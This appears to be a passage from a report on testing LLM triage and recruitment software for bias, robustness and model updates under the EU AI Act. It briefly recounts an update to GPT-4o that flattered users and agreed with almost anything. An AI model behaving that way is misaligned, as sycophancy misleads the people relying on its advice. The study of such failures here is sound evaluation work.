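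After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. They also wrongly advised women to manage at home more often than they did men, although their advice on this question varied more for men. A provider that compared only flip rates would therefore have identified men as the group at risk.

Removing gender from the messages did not solve this. Gourabathina and colleagues asked each model to guess the patient's gender from the remaining text and found similar gaps between patients it guessed were women and those it guessed were men. No model guessed correctly more than 60% of the time, so a man can apparently get worse advice because the model mistakes him for a woman.

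The study tested models that are now several generations old, and it had clinicians' answers for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit questions. The women and men in the data also had different complaints, which may explain part of the gap between them. Some alterations arguably changed the medical content too, since "I think I've developed a rash" is weaker evidence of a rash than "I've developed a rash". Gourabathina and colleagues treat the results as a sign of general brittleness and do not claim that any one change will reliably push advice in a particular direction.

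### A fair average and a gap in chest pain

A newer study, *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), shows how a model can pass a group comparison and still treat one kind of patient badly. It presented each of 9,346 emergency cases from a Boston hospital twice, with the patient described once as a woman and once as a man, using invented first names. Five models assigned an urgency level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

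The rates at which DeepSeek-V3.1 put women and men in the two most urgent levels differed by 2.4 percentage points, well within the 5-point limit the researchers had set in advance. But when the two versions of a case received different levels, the woman got the less urgent one 2.15 times as often as the man. For chest pain, the woman got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

Some of the changes in the same study may be random. All five models changed the urgency level in at least 9.9% of pairs, and Young and Matthews treat any rate above 5% as more than chance. However, they measured random variation for only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, where it was 0.4%. In another test, they removed name, age and gender from both versions, which should have left two identical texts. DeepSeek still changed its answer in 11.9% of pairs, about as often as before, and NVIDIA's Nemotron did so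 in 63.5%. Most of the changes in these two models' answers are therefore probably random.

The direction of the flips is better evidence. DeepSeek's flips were evenly balanced between women and men without the identifying details, but went two to one against women when those details were included. A provider should therefore check the direction of the flips separately for each complaint, much as a CV test should split its results by job.

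Instructions to be fair were as unreliable here as in the lending experiments. When Young and Matthews instructed the models to ignore demographics, the flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral Small and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano.

### Income, sexuality, dialect and race

Gender is only one of the cues in a patient's message. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models were more likely to recommend CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and to advise no further tests for low-income patients with the same symptoms.

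For other groups, the models recommended more care than symptoms justified. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that they were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients. Summaries of the study disagree about the baseline for that figure. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* uses what was clinically indicated, while *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* uses other groups. Under either baseline, a test that counts only missed care would not detect these excess recommendations. A special prompt reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases.

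Wording can also reveal who the patient is. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, was an early demonstration involving speakers of African American English. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* lists GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among the models that attached old racist stereotypes to the dialect. Training with human feedback had reduced openly racist output, but it had no effect on the dialect bias, according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. Those models are now outdated, and the study was not about medicine, but it remains relevant to test design because changing the dialect changes both the wording and the group.

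Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, tested a possible remedy for racial bias. They gave five models ten emergency cases, changed only the patient's race, and compared how highly each model ranked the diagnoses that experts considered most important. DeepSeek V3 had the smallest average difference between racial groups, at 0.26. They then built it into an **agent workflow**, in which one AI agent searched the web and a second consulted a collection of real cases with expert diagnoses. The average difference fell to 0.16.

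One measure got slightly worse. The share of statistically significant differences rose from zero to 1.7%, or one comparison in 60, but this means little because chance alone would produce about three in 60. A more serious doubt is whether the ten test cases were in the collection of cases that the second agent had to give a weight of 90% in its final answer. Xing and Gouliev do not report keeping them out. If they were included, the workflow may have looked up the right answers, and the improvement would not carry over to new patients.

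### Testing wording and groups together

The combined test applies every change of wording within every group and compares the failure rates. For gender, the provider writes each message in a female and a male version, with the same typing errors in the same places. This avoids the weakness in Gourabathina and colleagues' comparison, because the women and men then have identical complaints. Adding a version with no gender or social description lets the provider tell whether one group gets too little care or the other gets too much. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) included such a version alongside 33 descriptions of the patient in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*.

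Suppose a provider has 2,000 messages from patients who clinicians say need to see a doctor. At first, the software advises all of them to see one. A failure is a change in that advice to "stay at home", and the provider has set a failure limit of 2%.

| Writers | Messages | Failures when run again unchanged | Failures after typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 1,800 | 9 (0.5%) | 14 (0.8%) |
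| Second-language | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 14 (7.0%) |
| **All** | **2,000** | **10 (0.5%)** | **28 (1.4%)** |

When messages contain typing errors, the software sends home one in 14 of the second-language writers who need a doctor. It still passes an ordinary robustness test, because its overall failure rate is 1.4%, with an upper bound of about 1.9%, calculated as in the section on prompt wording. Comparing the two groups on unaltered messages also shows no difference, since the software fails 0.5% of the time for both.

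To measure the difference, let F(g, k) be the failure rate of group g after change k, and F(g, 0) its failure rate when the software runs the original again. The extra harm to group 1 compared with group 2 is

D = [F(1, k) − F(1, 0)] − [F(2, k) − F(2, 0)]

In the example, D = (7.0 − 0.5) − (0.8 − 0.5) = 6.2 percentage points. Subtracting the rerun rates removes the effect of random variation. D would be zero if typing errors caused 7% of both groups to fail, so the provider also needs the 2% limit for each group.

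Small groups need more messages than their share of patients would suggest. With 200 messages, a group can meet the 2% limit only if there are no failures, and a group with a true failure rate of 0.5% would do so only 37% of the time. With 1,000 messages, the same group could have up to 12 failures and still meet the limit, so it would almost certainly pass. The provider should therefore collect a similar number of messages from each group and use the groups' real shares only to calculate the overall average.

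Testing four patient groups with six wording changes produces 24 failure rates, and splitting them by complaint produces many more. The provider can keep the number manageable by choosing in advance the complaints where a delay is most dangerous, such as chest pain. If every rate has to stay below the limit, the extra comparisons make the test harder to pass by luck. A search for the largest gap between groups still needs the correction for multiple comparisons described for CV screening.

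A second limit should cover unnecessary care. Otherwise software that sends everyone to the emergency department would pass, and the crowding would delay treatment for seriously ill patients.

### When a different answer is right

Sex, age and ethnic origin can be medically relevant. Lower abdominal pain may be an emergency in a woman who could be pregnant, and a fever is more worrying in a newborn than in a healthy adult. Some diseases are more common in certain populations. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez et al., 2025) therefore defines bias as treating clinically identical patients differently without a clinical justification. This definition is sensible, but applying it still requires someone to decide what counts as a justification.

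The model's own explanation is not enough to justify a difference in priority. *Same child, different risk* cites research in which four commercial models repeated discredited medical claims about race. A medical-sounding reason can also be incomplete. Urgency depends on how dangerous a condition is as well as how common it is, and Young and Matthews cite a study in which, among patients under 50 in hospital with a heart attack, women died there more than twice as often as men. A provider would therefore find it hard to defend a lower priority for women in DeepSeek's chest pain results, even by arguing that heart attacks are more common in men.

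Hospitals' large archives of past triage decisions are a poor source of expected answers for a test, because they contain the errors that the test is supposed to find. Guerra-Adames and colleagues also point out that no gold standard exists for judging whether a triage decision was right. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites an American study of more than five million emergency visits, in which staff misjudged about a third of the most urgent cases. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to receive too low a priority.

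A model can learn such patterns from past triage records. Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained one to imitate triage decisions at Bordeaux University Hospital, and it gave the female version of a case a less urgent level about 1.1 percentage points more often than an otherwise identical male version. They consider the effect small and do not claim that it harmed patients. Still, a provider that tested its software only for agreement with those records would count this pattern as correct. Patients' later outcomes are a useful check, but they cannot replace a judgement based on what the nurse knew at the time.

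Clinicians, preferably ones who did not help build the product, should set the expected answers. Before the test, they would decide for each pair of cases whether the answer must be the same, may differ or must differ, and note the guideline or evidence behind any difference. They should also check whether a change of tone has altered the medical content. If each clinician first assesses only one version of a case, the comparison between versions is less likely to influence the assessment.

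The experts on a panel will not always agree. Guerra-Adames and colleagues cite agreement scores between human experts of 0.61 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. When a panel is split between two neighbouring urgency levels, the provider could accept either, as long as it does so for every group. It should record the split, because a model that always chooses the lower level for women and the higher one for men would pass each case and still be biased. The panel decides only what good care would be, and the provider still has to set the limits.

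### Second-language writers and smaller languages

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, so Article 9 covers the risk of worse advice for people who write in a second language. These patients may also belong to the vulnerable groups in Article 9(9). Gourabathina and colleagues used typing errors and extra spaces partly to represent patients with limited English, but their software altered 3% of characters at random, producing words such as "feWw" and "somekthing".

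People writing in a second language may leave out articles, choose the wrong tense or translate a phrase word for word. A Spanish speaker with a cold might write "I am constipated", because *constipado* means having a cold. A spelling checker would not catch this, and the patient would get advice for the wrong illness. For some messages the system should ask the patient a question, and the expected answers in the test should allow for that. To test for these mistakes, a provider needs real messages from second-language writers, or at least messages that such writers compose from a description of symptoms. Clinicians can then match these with fluent messages of the same urgency.

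Testing in other EU languages is harder because grammar can reveal a patient's gender. In French, a woman writes *je suis tombée* and a man *je suis tombé* for "I fell". Polish marks gender in most first-person verbs in the past tense. Removing the name and the gender field does not hide this. Swapping gender also takes more work. Guerra-Adames and colleagues found that the swap changed articles, adjectives and participles in French, so the two versions differed more than in English. They had two people, one of them an emergency doctor, check 500 of the rewritten French notes. A provider would need a similar check in every language it sells in.

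*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, cites research that found bias in Spanish models. But most of the studies in this section used English text, and their results are weak evidence about Estonian or Maltese, for which models have far less training text. A provider should treat each language as a group in the combined test. Machine translation of an English test set is a poor shortcut because it tends to produce tidy sentences and removes the mistakes that the test is meant to include.

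Some products translate each message into English before the model assesses it. The translation step is then part of the system, and a translation error can make a serious symptom sound harmless. If the system fails the test in one language, the provider can exclude that language from the intended purpose, but the software will still receive messages in it. A CV screener can refuse an application in an unsupported language and ask for another version. Triage software should pass the message to a nurse immediately, because a patient who gets an error message may conclude that the problem can wait.

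## Model updates: when the supplier changes the model

A provider that has tested its triage software in every language and for every patient group has evidence about one version of one model. If the supplier replaces that version, the test report no longer describes the software in use. Flip rates, gaps between groups and sensitivity to typing errors can all change, and a bias can reverse, as hiring bias did between GPT-3.5 and most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested.

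### What happened when models changed

The best-known study of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first draft of their paper, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

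The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that neither result showed a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime, and both versions were mostly guessing. GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" in March and "not prime" in June. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, and accuracy still fell, from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. In the programming test, the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which kept it from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version's code did better than the March version's.

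The objection is right about ability, but it should not reassure a provider. A product that ran GPT-4's code directly would have stopped working in most cases, however good the code was. The change in guessing is more worrying, because a model that now rejects the doubtful candidates it used to invite may be as capable as before but turns away more people.

A supplier's own tests can miss such changes. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to restore the earlier version three days later. It wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy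 and released the update anyway. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A triage tool built on such a model might agree too readily with a patient who writes "it's probably just heartburn", and a test set would not reveal this unless it included patients who play down their symptoms.

Suppliers also retire models, and a provider can't postpone a retirement the way it can postpone an upgrade for a while. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Opus, one of the models in the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, from its general API on 5 January 2026, about six months after announcing its retirement. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice.

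### Which changes a provider can see

| Change | Example in a CV screener | Can the provider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The supplier puts a new model behind a general name | Only from an announcement or a changed identifier; a provider that orders a dated version decides when to switch |
| Silent adjustment | The supplier changes a safety filter or its server software | Usually not |
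| Retirement | A dated version stops working | Yes, if it reads the supplier's notices |
| New system prompt | The provider rewrites its standing instructions, or the supplier rewrites hidden ones in a ready-made assistant | Its own, yes; the supplier's, no |
| New retrieval data | An employer uploads a new skills profile, which the screener adds to the prompt | Only if it records what employers upload |
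| Fine-tuning | The provider trains the model further on new examples | Yes, unless somebody else does the training |

A system's risks can change even when nobody changes the model, the code or the training data. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper by Schnurr (2026) for the think tank CERRE, describes a human resources department that adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Schnurr also includes changes to filters and human oversight among these changes. For example, an employer changes the system's risks if it stops asking a second recruiter to check borderline cases.

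A provider can catch some silent changes by sending the same 200 borderline CVs to the model every night and comparing the decisions with stored ones. If 2% of decisions differ by chance, the provider should expect about four differences a night. An alarm set at 12 differences would go off by chance roughly once every three and a half years. If a supplier's change altered 10% of the decisions, the alarm would have about a 98% chance of going off on the first night. The alarm would show only that something had changed, because 200 CVs usually include too few from any one group to show which groups the change had disadvantaged.

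### When an update is a substantial modification

Article 3(23), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a **substantial modification** as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, and Recital 128 treats the modified system as a new one.

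A new model rarely alters the purpose of a CV screener, so most disputes will be about whether the update "affected" the system's compliance. If "affected" meant that the system no longer complies, the rule would be almost pointless, because a provider may not sell a non-compliant system anyway. The word could also cover any effect, however small, but then every update would count, because every update changes some answers.

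As a middle course, Schnurr proposes that official guidance focus on new functions that create or increase risks, and on significant changes in performance, bias or robustness. The test in the Commission's Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product law, is similar. It is whether the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased, and software updates are treated as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Either test covers an update that causes many more errors for one group of applicants, but not one that only corrects a date format.

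The provider can't tell which kind of update it has until it has tested the new version, so it needs much the same tests in every case. The update's legal classification mainly affects the provider's other obligations. For CV screening and credit scoring, a new assessment adds less work than it might seem to, because the provider carries it out itself. Under the Blue Guide, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected, but it is hard to name an aspect of a language model's output that new weights could not affect. A provider of triage software that counts as a medical device may also have to wait for an outside body's assessment.

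A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning changes in advance. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation, but it mentions only systems that continue to learn after release. A CV screener built on a bought model may not qualify, because the model does not normally learn from the applicants it assesses. The provider can instead rely on Article 3(23), which excludes foreseen or planned changes from the definition of "substantial modification" for every kind of system. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment.

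They can't draw it as broadly as they like. "We may replace the model at any time" predicts a change but not its effects, and if that were enough, no model update could ever be a substantial modification. For systems that learn, Schnurr argues that changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, and the same condition makes sense for a new model. A useful plan would specify:

- which changes it covers, such as the next version from the same supplier;
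- which tests the new version must pass, with limits for each group;
- who decides on release, and what happens after a failure.

If a new version meets those limits, an authority can check that the provider planned for it. Employers never receive a version that fails them. The plan would not cover a new function. In one of Schnurr's cases, an employer adds video analysis to a CV screener and starts using it for internal promotions, which changes the risks and the purpose.

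Small updates can also add up. If five updates each lower one group's accuracy by 1.5 points, each stays within a 2-point limit, but together they lower it by 7.5 points. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether minor updates have together become a substantial modification, while keeping routine updates outside the regime so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. Companies that update software constantly would benefit from that leniency, and CERRE acknowledges support or input for the publication series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The periodic check is a sensible condition for the leniency. A provider can build it into every retest by comparing each new version with both the previous one and the one it originally assessed. The original may have been retired by then, so the provider should store all of that version's answers to the test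 set.

### Can an unannounced change count?

The definition of a substantial modification covers any "change to an AI system", whoever makes it, so a supplier's silent update can qualify if it affects compliance. The provider's lack of knowledge about the update may count in its favour when an authority sets a fine, but applicants are still subject to the new model. A provider that used the supplier's general model name when a dated version was available also accepted the risk of such updates.

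It is less clear who would be responsible, but the better view is that the software firm remains the provider. Under Article 25(1)(b), a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this provision could make a model supplier that updates its model the provider of every CV screener and credit tool built on it. The legislators probably didn't mean this, since the supplier is changing its own product, often without knowing what its customers have built, and the chapter on general-purpose models already sets the supplier's duties. The software firm has to secure notice of changes in its contract with the supplier because, as Schnurr observes, the Act largely leaves open how companies along the supply chain should tell each other about modifications.

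Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but they were still forthcoming in June 2026. The closest official model so far is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification very similarly. According to Schnurr, the draft's test is whether a software update introduces new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, and it gives worked examples of updates that count as substantial modifications and updates that do not. Because the draft deals with cyberattacks, a provider can use its method but not its thresholds. It also remains unclear whether an update to one product can count as a modification of another product whose inputs it alters, since the rule requires the *system* itself to have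 changed.

Schnurr illustrates this with a hospital that uses several AI systems in sequence. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward for deterioration and sets its alarm threshold partly from that estimate. The first system's provider recalibrates its model under a plan it had declared in advance, which improves accuracy for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores on a different scale from the ones it was tested on, so its alarms may become less reliable even though its provider has changed nothing. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, and the ward system's provider can find the problem only by monitoring.

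### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems released before the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Recital 177 treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This equivalence is hard to apply because systems released before the date never needed a conformity assessment under the Act, so their providers had no initial assessment in which to plan for a new model. A provider could write such a plan voluntarily, but a court might not accept it as a substitute.

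Suppose a firm releases a CV screener in October 2027, built on a specific dated version of a supplier's model. The high-risk requirements start to apply to recruitment on 2 December, but the screener is exempt because it was released earlier. In autumn 2028 the supplier retires that version, and the firm has to switch to another. If the screener's judgements about groups of applicants change noticeably, the exemption has probably ended. The firm could argue that the model is a replaceable part, like a processor in a computer, but this argument is weak because the model does the judging that makes the screener high-risk.

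If a product is built on a supplier's model, the exemption may last only as long as that model does. A firm that plans to rely on the exemption should have its Article 9 process ready before the supplier retires the model. If the firm uses a general model name instead of a specific version, the supplier might update the model without notice, and the firm could lose the exemption without knowing when.

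### Testing a new version

The provider first requests a dated version of the model and records the version identifier with every answer. It then runs the old and new versions on the same test cases in the same week, repeating each case several times. Otherwise it might mistake random variation, or a fault on the supplier's servers, for a difference between versions.

Nobody may change the test cases or the expected answers after seeing the results. A new model often needs a new prompt, and developers will want to adjust it until the scores improve. They need separate cases for that work, or they will end up fitting the prompt to the frozen test set. The frozen set also becomes outdated, since CVs and job adverts collected in 2027 will not reflect the applicants of 2030. The provider should therefore add recent cases as a second set and report both results.

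Before the test, the provider sets the limits for acceptance. For the CV screener they might be:

- accuracy for every group stays within 3 points of the version originally assessed;
- changing only the name alters no more than 1% of decisions;
- typing errors and changes of layout stay within their existing limits, overall and for each group;
- the screener's software can read every answer.

A measured value just inside a limit is not enough if its margin of error extends past the limit, as the section on prompt wording explains.

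If the new version passes, the provider can run it in the background on real applications while recruiters see only the old version's scores. This shows how it handles current CVs without affecting anyone's chances, although data protection law still applies. The provider can then move a few job adverts at a time to the new version. Sending a random tenth of applicants to it would be a mistake, because two people competing for the same job could be scored by different models.

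Schnurr warns that a live comparison of this kind could count either as development work or as use of the modified system. The Act's exemption for development does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets out a separate route for these tests, which requires registration, a testing plan and the informed consent of the people involved. A provider would do better to complete any new conformity assessment before the new version affects any applicant.

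Finally, the provider needs a way to return to the previous model version. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because it owned the model, but a customer can return to an old version only while the supplier still offers it. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice of a retirement, a firm that spends 30 days on tests and 20 on a staged release has ten days left to go back. After that, it has to use another tested model or human recruiters. Testing a second supplier's model in advance costs money, but it protects the firm if the new version fails when the old one is about to be retired.

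### Same accuracy, different errors

Suppose recruiters have agreed on the right decision, invite or reject, for each of 1,000 CVs. The old and new versions of the model each get 900 right, so both are 90% accurate. A provider that looks only at accuracy will release the update.

Comparing the two versions case by case shows that 60 right answers became wrong and 60 wrong ones became right, so the new version changed 120 of the 1,000 decisions, or 12%. Of the 60 new errors, 45 affect applicants from one minority group, who make up 200 of the 1,000 applicants. In the table, the old version is assumed to be equally accurate for both groups, and ten of the 60 corrections are assumed to be for minority applicants.

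| | Majority (800) | Minority (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under the old version | 720 (90%) | 180 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Right answers that became wrong | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Right under the new version | 755 (94.4%) | 145 (72.5%) | 900 (90%) |

The assumption about the corrections matters less than it seems. The old version made only 20 errors in the minority group, so even if the new one had corrected them all, accuracy for the group would have fallen to

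(180 − 45 + 20) / 200 = 77.5%

McNemar's test, introduced in the section on CV screening, gives (60 − 60)² / 120 = 0 for all applicants together, which is no sign of a change in accuracy. For the minority alone it gives

(45 − 10)² / (45 + 10) = 22.3

A value this large would occur by chance only two or three times in a million. Accuracy for the minority has fallen by 17.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Some of the 120 changed decisions may still be random, and rerunning the old version would show roughly how many. But if the new errors were spread randomly, the minority, which makes up a fifth of the applicants, should have about a fifth of them, or 12 instead of 45.

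The provider also has to check what kind of errors these are. If most of the 45 are suitable applicants whom the new version rejects, the update has damaged equal opportunity. If most are unsuitable applicants whom it now invites, the minority has not lost interviews, and the main problem is the quality of the shortlist.

In the first case, the update is very likely a substantial modification unless the provider planned for it. The accuracy figure in the instructions for use is still correct, but the risk of discrimination has grown. If the limit is 3 points per group, the new version fails, and the provider keeps the old one while it looks for the cause. The new model may, for example, read foreign qualifications differently, which a separate extraction step could fix. The provider cannot defend the update by pointing to the 60 corrected decisions, because 50 of them concerned applicants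 outside the minority.

### From the logs to an incident report

A frozen test set can't contain every kind of applicant, so the provider also has to monitor the system in use. Article 72 requires the provider to have a **post-market monitoring** system for collecting and analysing data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and the plan for collecting them is part of the technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to prescribe a template for the plan. The Commission's Omnibus proposal replaced the template with guidance, which would give providers more freedom over the plan's form.

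Monitoring depends on logs. Under prEN 18229-1, the draft logging standard in iTeh Standards' catalogue, a system must be able to record events that help identify risks and possible substantial modifications. Under the definition of traceability in the May 2026 draft, the logs should also let an authority verify that the system was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market. An authority can't verify this from a log that records only "CV 4,117: reject", so the log also needs to include the model identifier, the versions of the prompt and the retrieval data, the settings and the raw answer.

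Some of the draft's requirements depend on the kind of harm. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. This could apply to CV screening, because a rejected applicant usually can't get the same job later. Long storage conflicts with applicants' privacy, so the provider should record why it chose the retention period.

The provider can use the logs to track the share of applicants invited for each job, the share of answers its software couldn't read, and how often recruiters overrule the screener. If any of these figures jumps on the day the model identifier changes, the update is the likely cause. The provider can compare groups only if it knows who belongs to them, and it may lack that data even if the employer has it. Monitoring also reveals little about suitable applicants whom the screener rejected, because no employer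 finds out how they would have performed. The provider can ask recruiters to assess a random sample of rejected CVs without seeing the score.

**Feedback loops** are harder to notice because they work slowly. Suppose a screener adds recently shortlisted CVs to its prompt as examples of good candidates, and half of these come from women. Each month, the odds that a shortlisted candidate is a woman are 10% lower than among the examples, and the new shortlist supplies the next month's examples. After five months the odds fall from 1 to 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the share of women is 0.59 / 1.59 = 37%. The share falls by less than 3 percentage points each month, so a provider that compares each month only with the one before could miss the trend. It should also compare each month with the first.

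The model's weights never change in this example, so a provider might argue that its system does not "continue to learn" and that Article 15's rule on feedback loops doesn't apply. Article 9 would still cover the risk, because the provider can foresee it. The provider adds the finding to its risk analysis and includes the feedback loop in its tests for the next update.

If a finding amounts to a serious incident, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* obliges the provider to report it to the market surveillance authority. The definition in Article 3(49) includes deaths and serious harm to health, but also any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. In Osborne Clarke's text of the definition, harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, but the part on fundamental rights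 has no such qualifier. Read literally, the definition could make a single unlawful rejection because of ethnic origin a serious incident.

If the provider found the 45 new errors in the example before release, they would not be an incident, because no real applicant had been harmed. If they occurred in use, the provider would have to consider whether employers had broken discrimination law by relying on the scores, without waiting for a court to decide. Article 73 requires the provider to report an incident once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death.

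Draft guidance and a form for reporting serious AI incidents have been available since September 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start date, but it predates the Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk requirements. Financial firms already report major technical failures under other EU rules. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, for AI systems in financial services, the AI Act requires an additional report only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals. A bank whose credit model starts refusing one group after an update would therefore need a process for reporting bias as well as its existing one for system failures.

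Article 73 forbids a provider investigating such a problem to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. A provider that wants to return to the old model should therefore save the logs, the prompt and the new version's answers to the test set, notify the authority, and then switch back. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the saved answers may be the only evidence left after the next update.

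An authority can also act on its own under Article 79. If it has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system does not comply, the authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within no more than 15 working days. A firm could meet that deadline if it has an older version or a second model that it has already tested. Otherwise it would have to find and test a replacement, and would probably have to take its screener off the market.

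## Two banks' methods for documenting language-model systems

An authority that investigates a CV screener will probably start with the provider's documents. Article 11 and Annex IV of the AI Act specify what the technical documentation must contain, but not how to turn test results into a file that an outsider can check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* finds that there are few practical methods for turning the Act's requirements into verifiable checks, and that this shortage contributes to uneven readiness across the member states.

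Two projects from late 2026 take opposite approaches to documenting language-model systems. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo worked with researchers on HR-RAI, a long list of questions for providers of recruitment software. Staff at the French bank BNP Paribas built VERA, a dashboard for test results.

### HR-RAI: 488 questions about a recruitment system

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* introduces HR-RAI, which researchers at three universities in Pisa created with the bank's AI developers and compliance staff. They divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and wrote 488 questions about those items. Developers answer the questions and attach evidence, and the compliance team uses the answers to judge whether the system satisfies every item.

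About 60 of the questions concern Article 9, and they follow its paragraphs. Among other things, the provider has to explain:

- what triggers a new round of risk management (paragraph 2);
- which risks come from the bought model, including updates outside the provider's control (paragraph 2(a));
- how it defines and measures acceptable residual risk (paragraph 5);
- whether the test conditions resemble real use (paragraph 6);
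- why it chose its metrics and thresholds, which alternatives it considered, and what limitations its choice has (paragraph 8).

The researchers suggest evidence for seven of the 488 questions. Question 9.2.a.1 covers the known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the system as intended. For a screener that scores candidates, they suggest a structured comparison of outputs across demographic or language groups, and tests that vary the applicant profiles, as the CV audits did by swapping names. For open models, they also suggest results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule.

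These are sensible suggestions, but they leave out the number of CVs, the size of an acceptable difference and the need to rerun identical CVs. A provider could answer all 488 questions and still release a biased screener, because none of the questions has a pass mark. The question about thresholds is still useful, because an authority can challenge a firm's written reasons for choosing 1% over 0.5%.

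HR-RAI describes an abstract recruitment system that uses a bought model without further training. The paper includes a simplified example but no completed file for a real screener, and it leaves user studies to future research. It therefore does not measure how long the answers take or whether they help developers find risks they would otherwise have missed.

A provider also has to adapt the questions. The data-management questions cover only test data, which assumes the narrower reading of Article 10, so a firm that fine-tunes its model needs additional questions. One question on special-category data still refers to the old Article 10(5) instead of Article 4a.

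### VERA: from test results to a release meeting

At BNP Paribas, engineers test a language model, but the model's owner and business managers approve its release, and compliance or risk staff supervise the process. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems this division of work caused over a year of preparing release decisions.

The managers couldn't use the test software, which runs from a command line, so an engineer brought a summary slide to the meeting and nobody could check the results behind its numbers. When a reviewer asked which tests produced a score of 0.50 for admitting to being an AI, someone had to search a 209-line log for ten responses. Staff also wrote the documentation after the test, so when engineers repeated a test, the documentation could describe a different run.

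In VERA, a reviewer chooses a model, starts the tests in a browser and can open any score to see the tests and answers it is based on. The exported report identifies the run that produced it. The bank hosts VERA itself because prompts and answers must not pass through another company.

The categories come from *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), which translated the Act into technical requirements for language models. There are 18 of them, and VERA can score twelve:

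| Requirement | Test in VERA |
|---|---|
| Robustness | General-knowledge questions with altered wording |
| Cyber resilience | Harmful requests and other attacks |
| Data adequacy, copyright, privacy | A scan of an artificial collection of documents |
| Capabilities, calibration | Knowledge, mathematics and programming; whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy |
| AI disclosure, watermarking | Whether the model admits to being an AI; a statistical search for hidden marks in its text |
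| Representation bias, fairness | Questions that invite stereotypes; predictions of people's income from census data |
| Toxicity | Sentences that may lead the model into offensive text |

For environmental impact, VERA records the energy that the test itself uses. Named reviewers assess explainability and corrigibility, and staff make written declarations about the other three requirements.

### What VERA's scores measure

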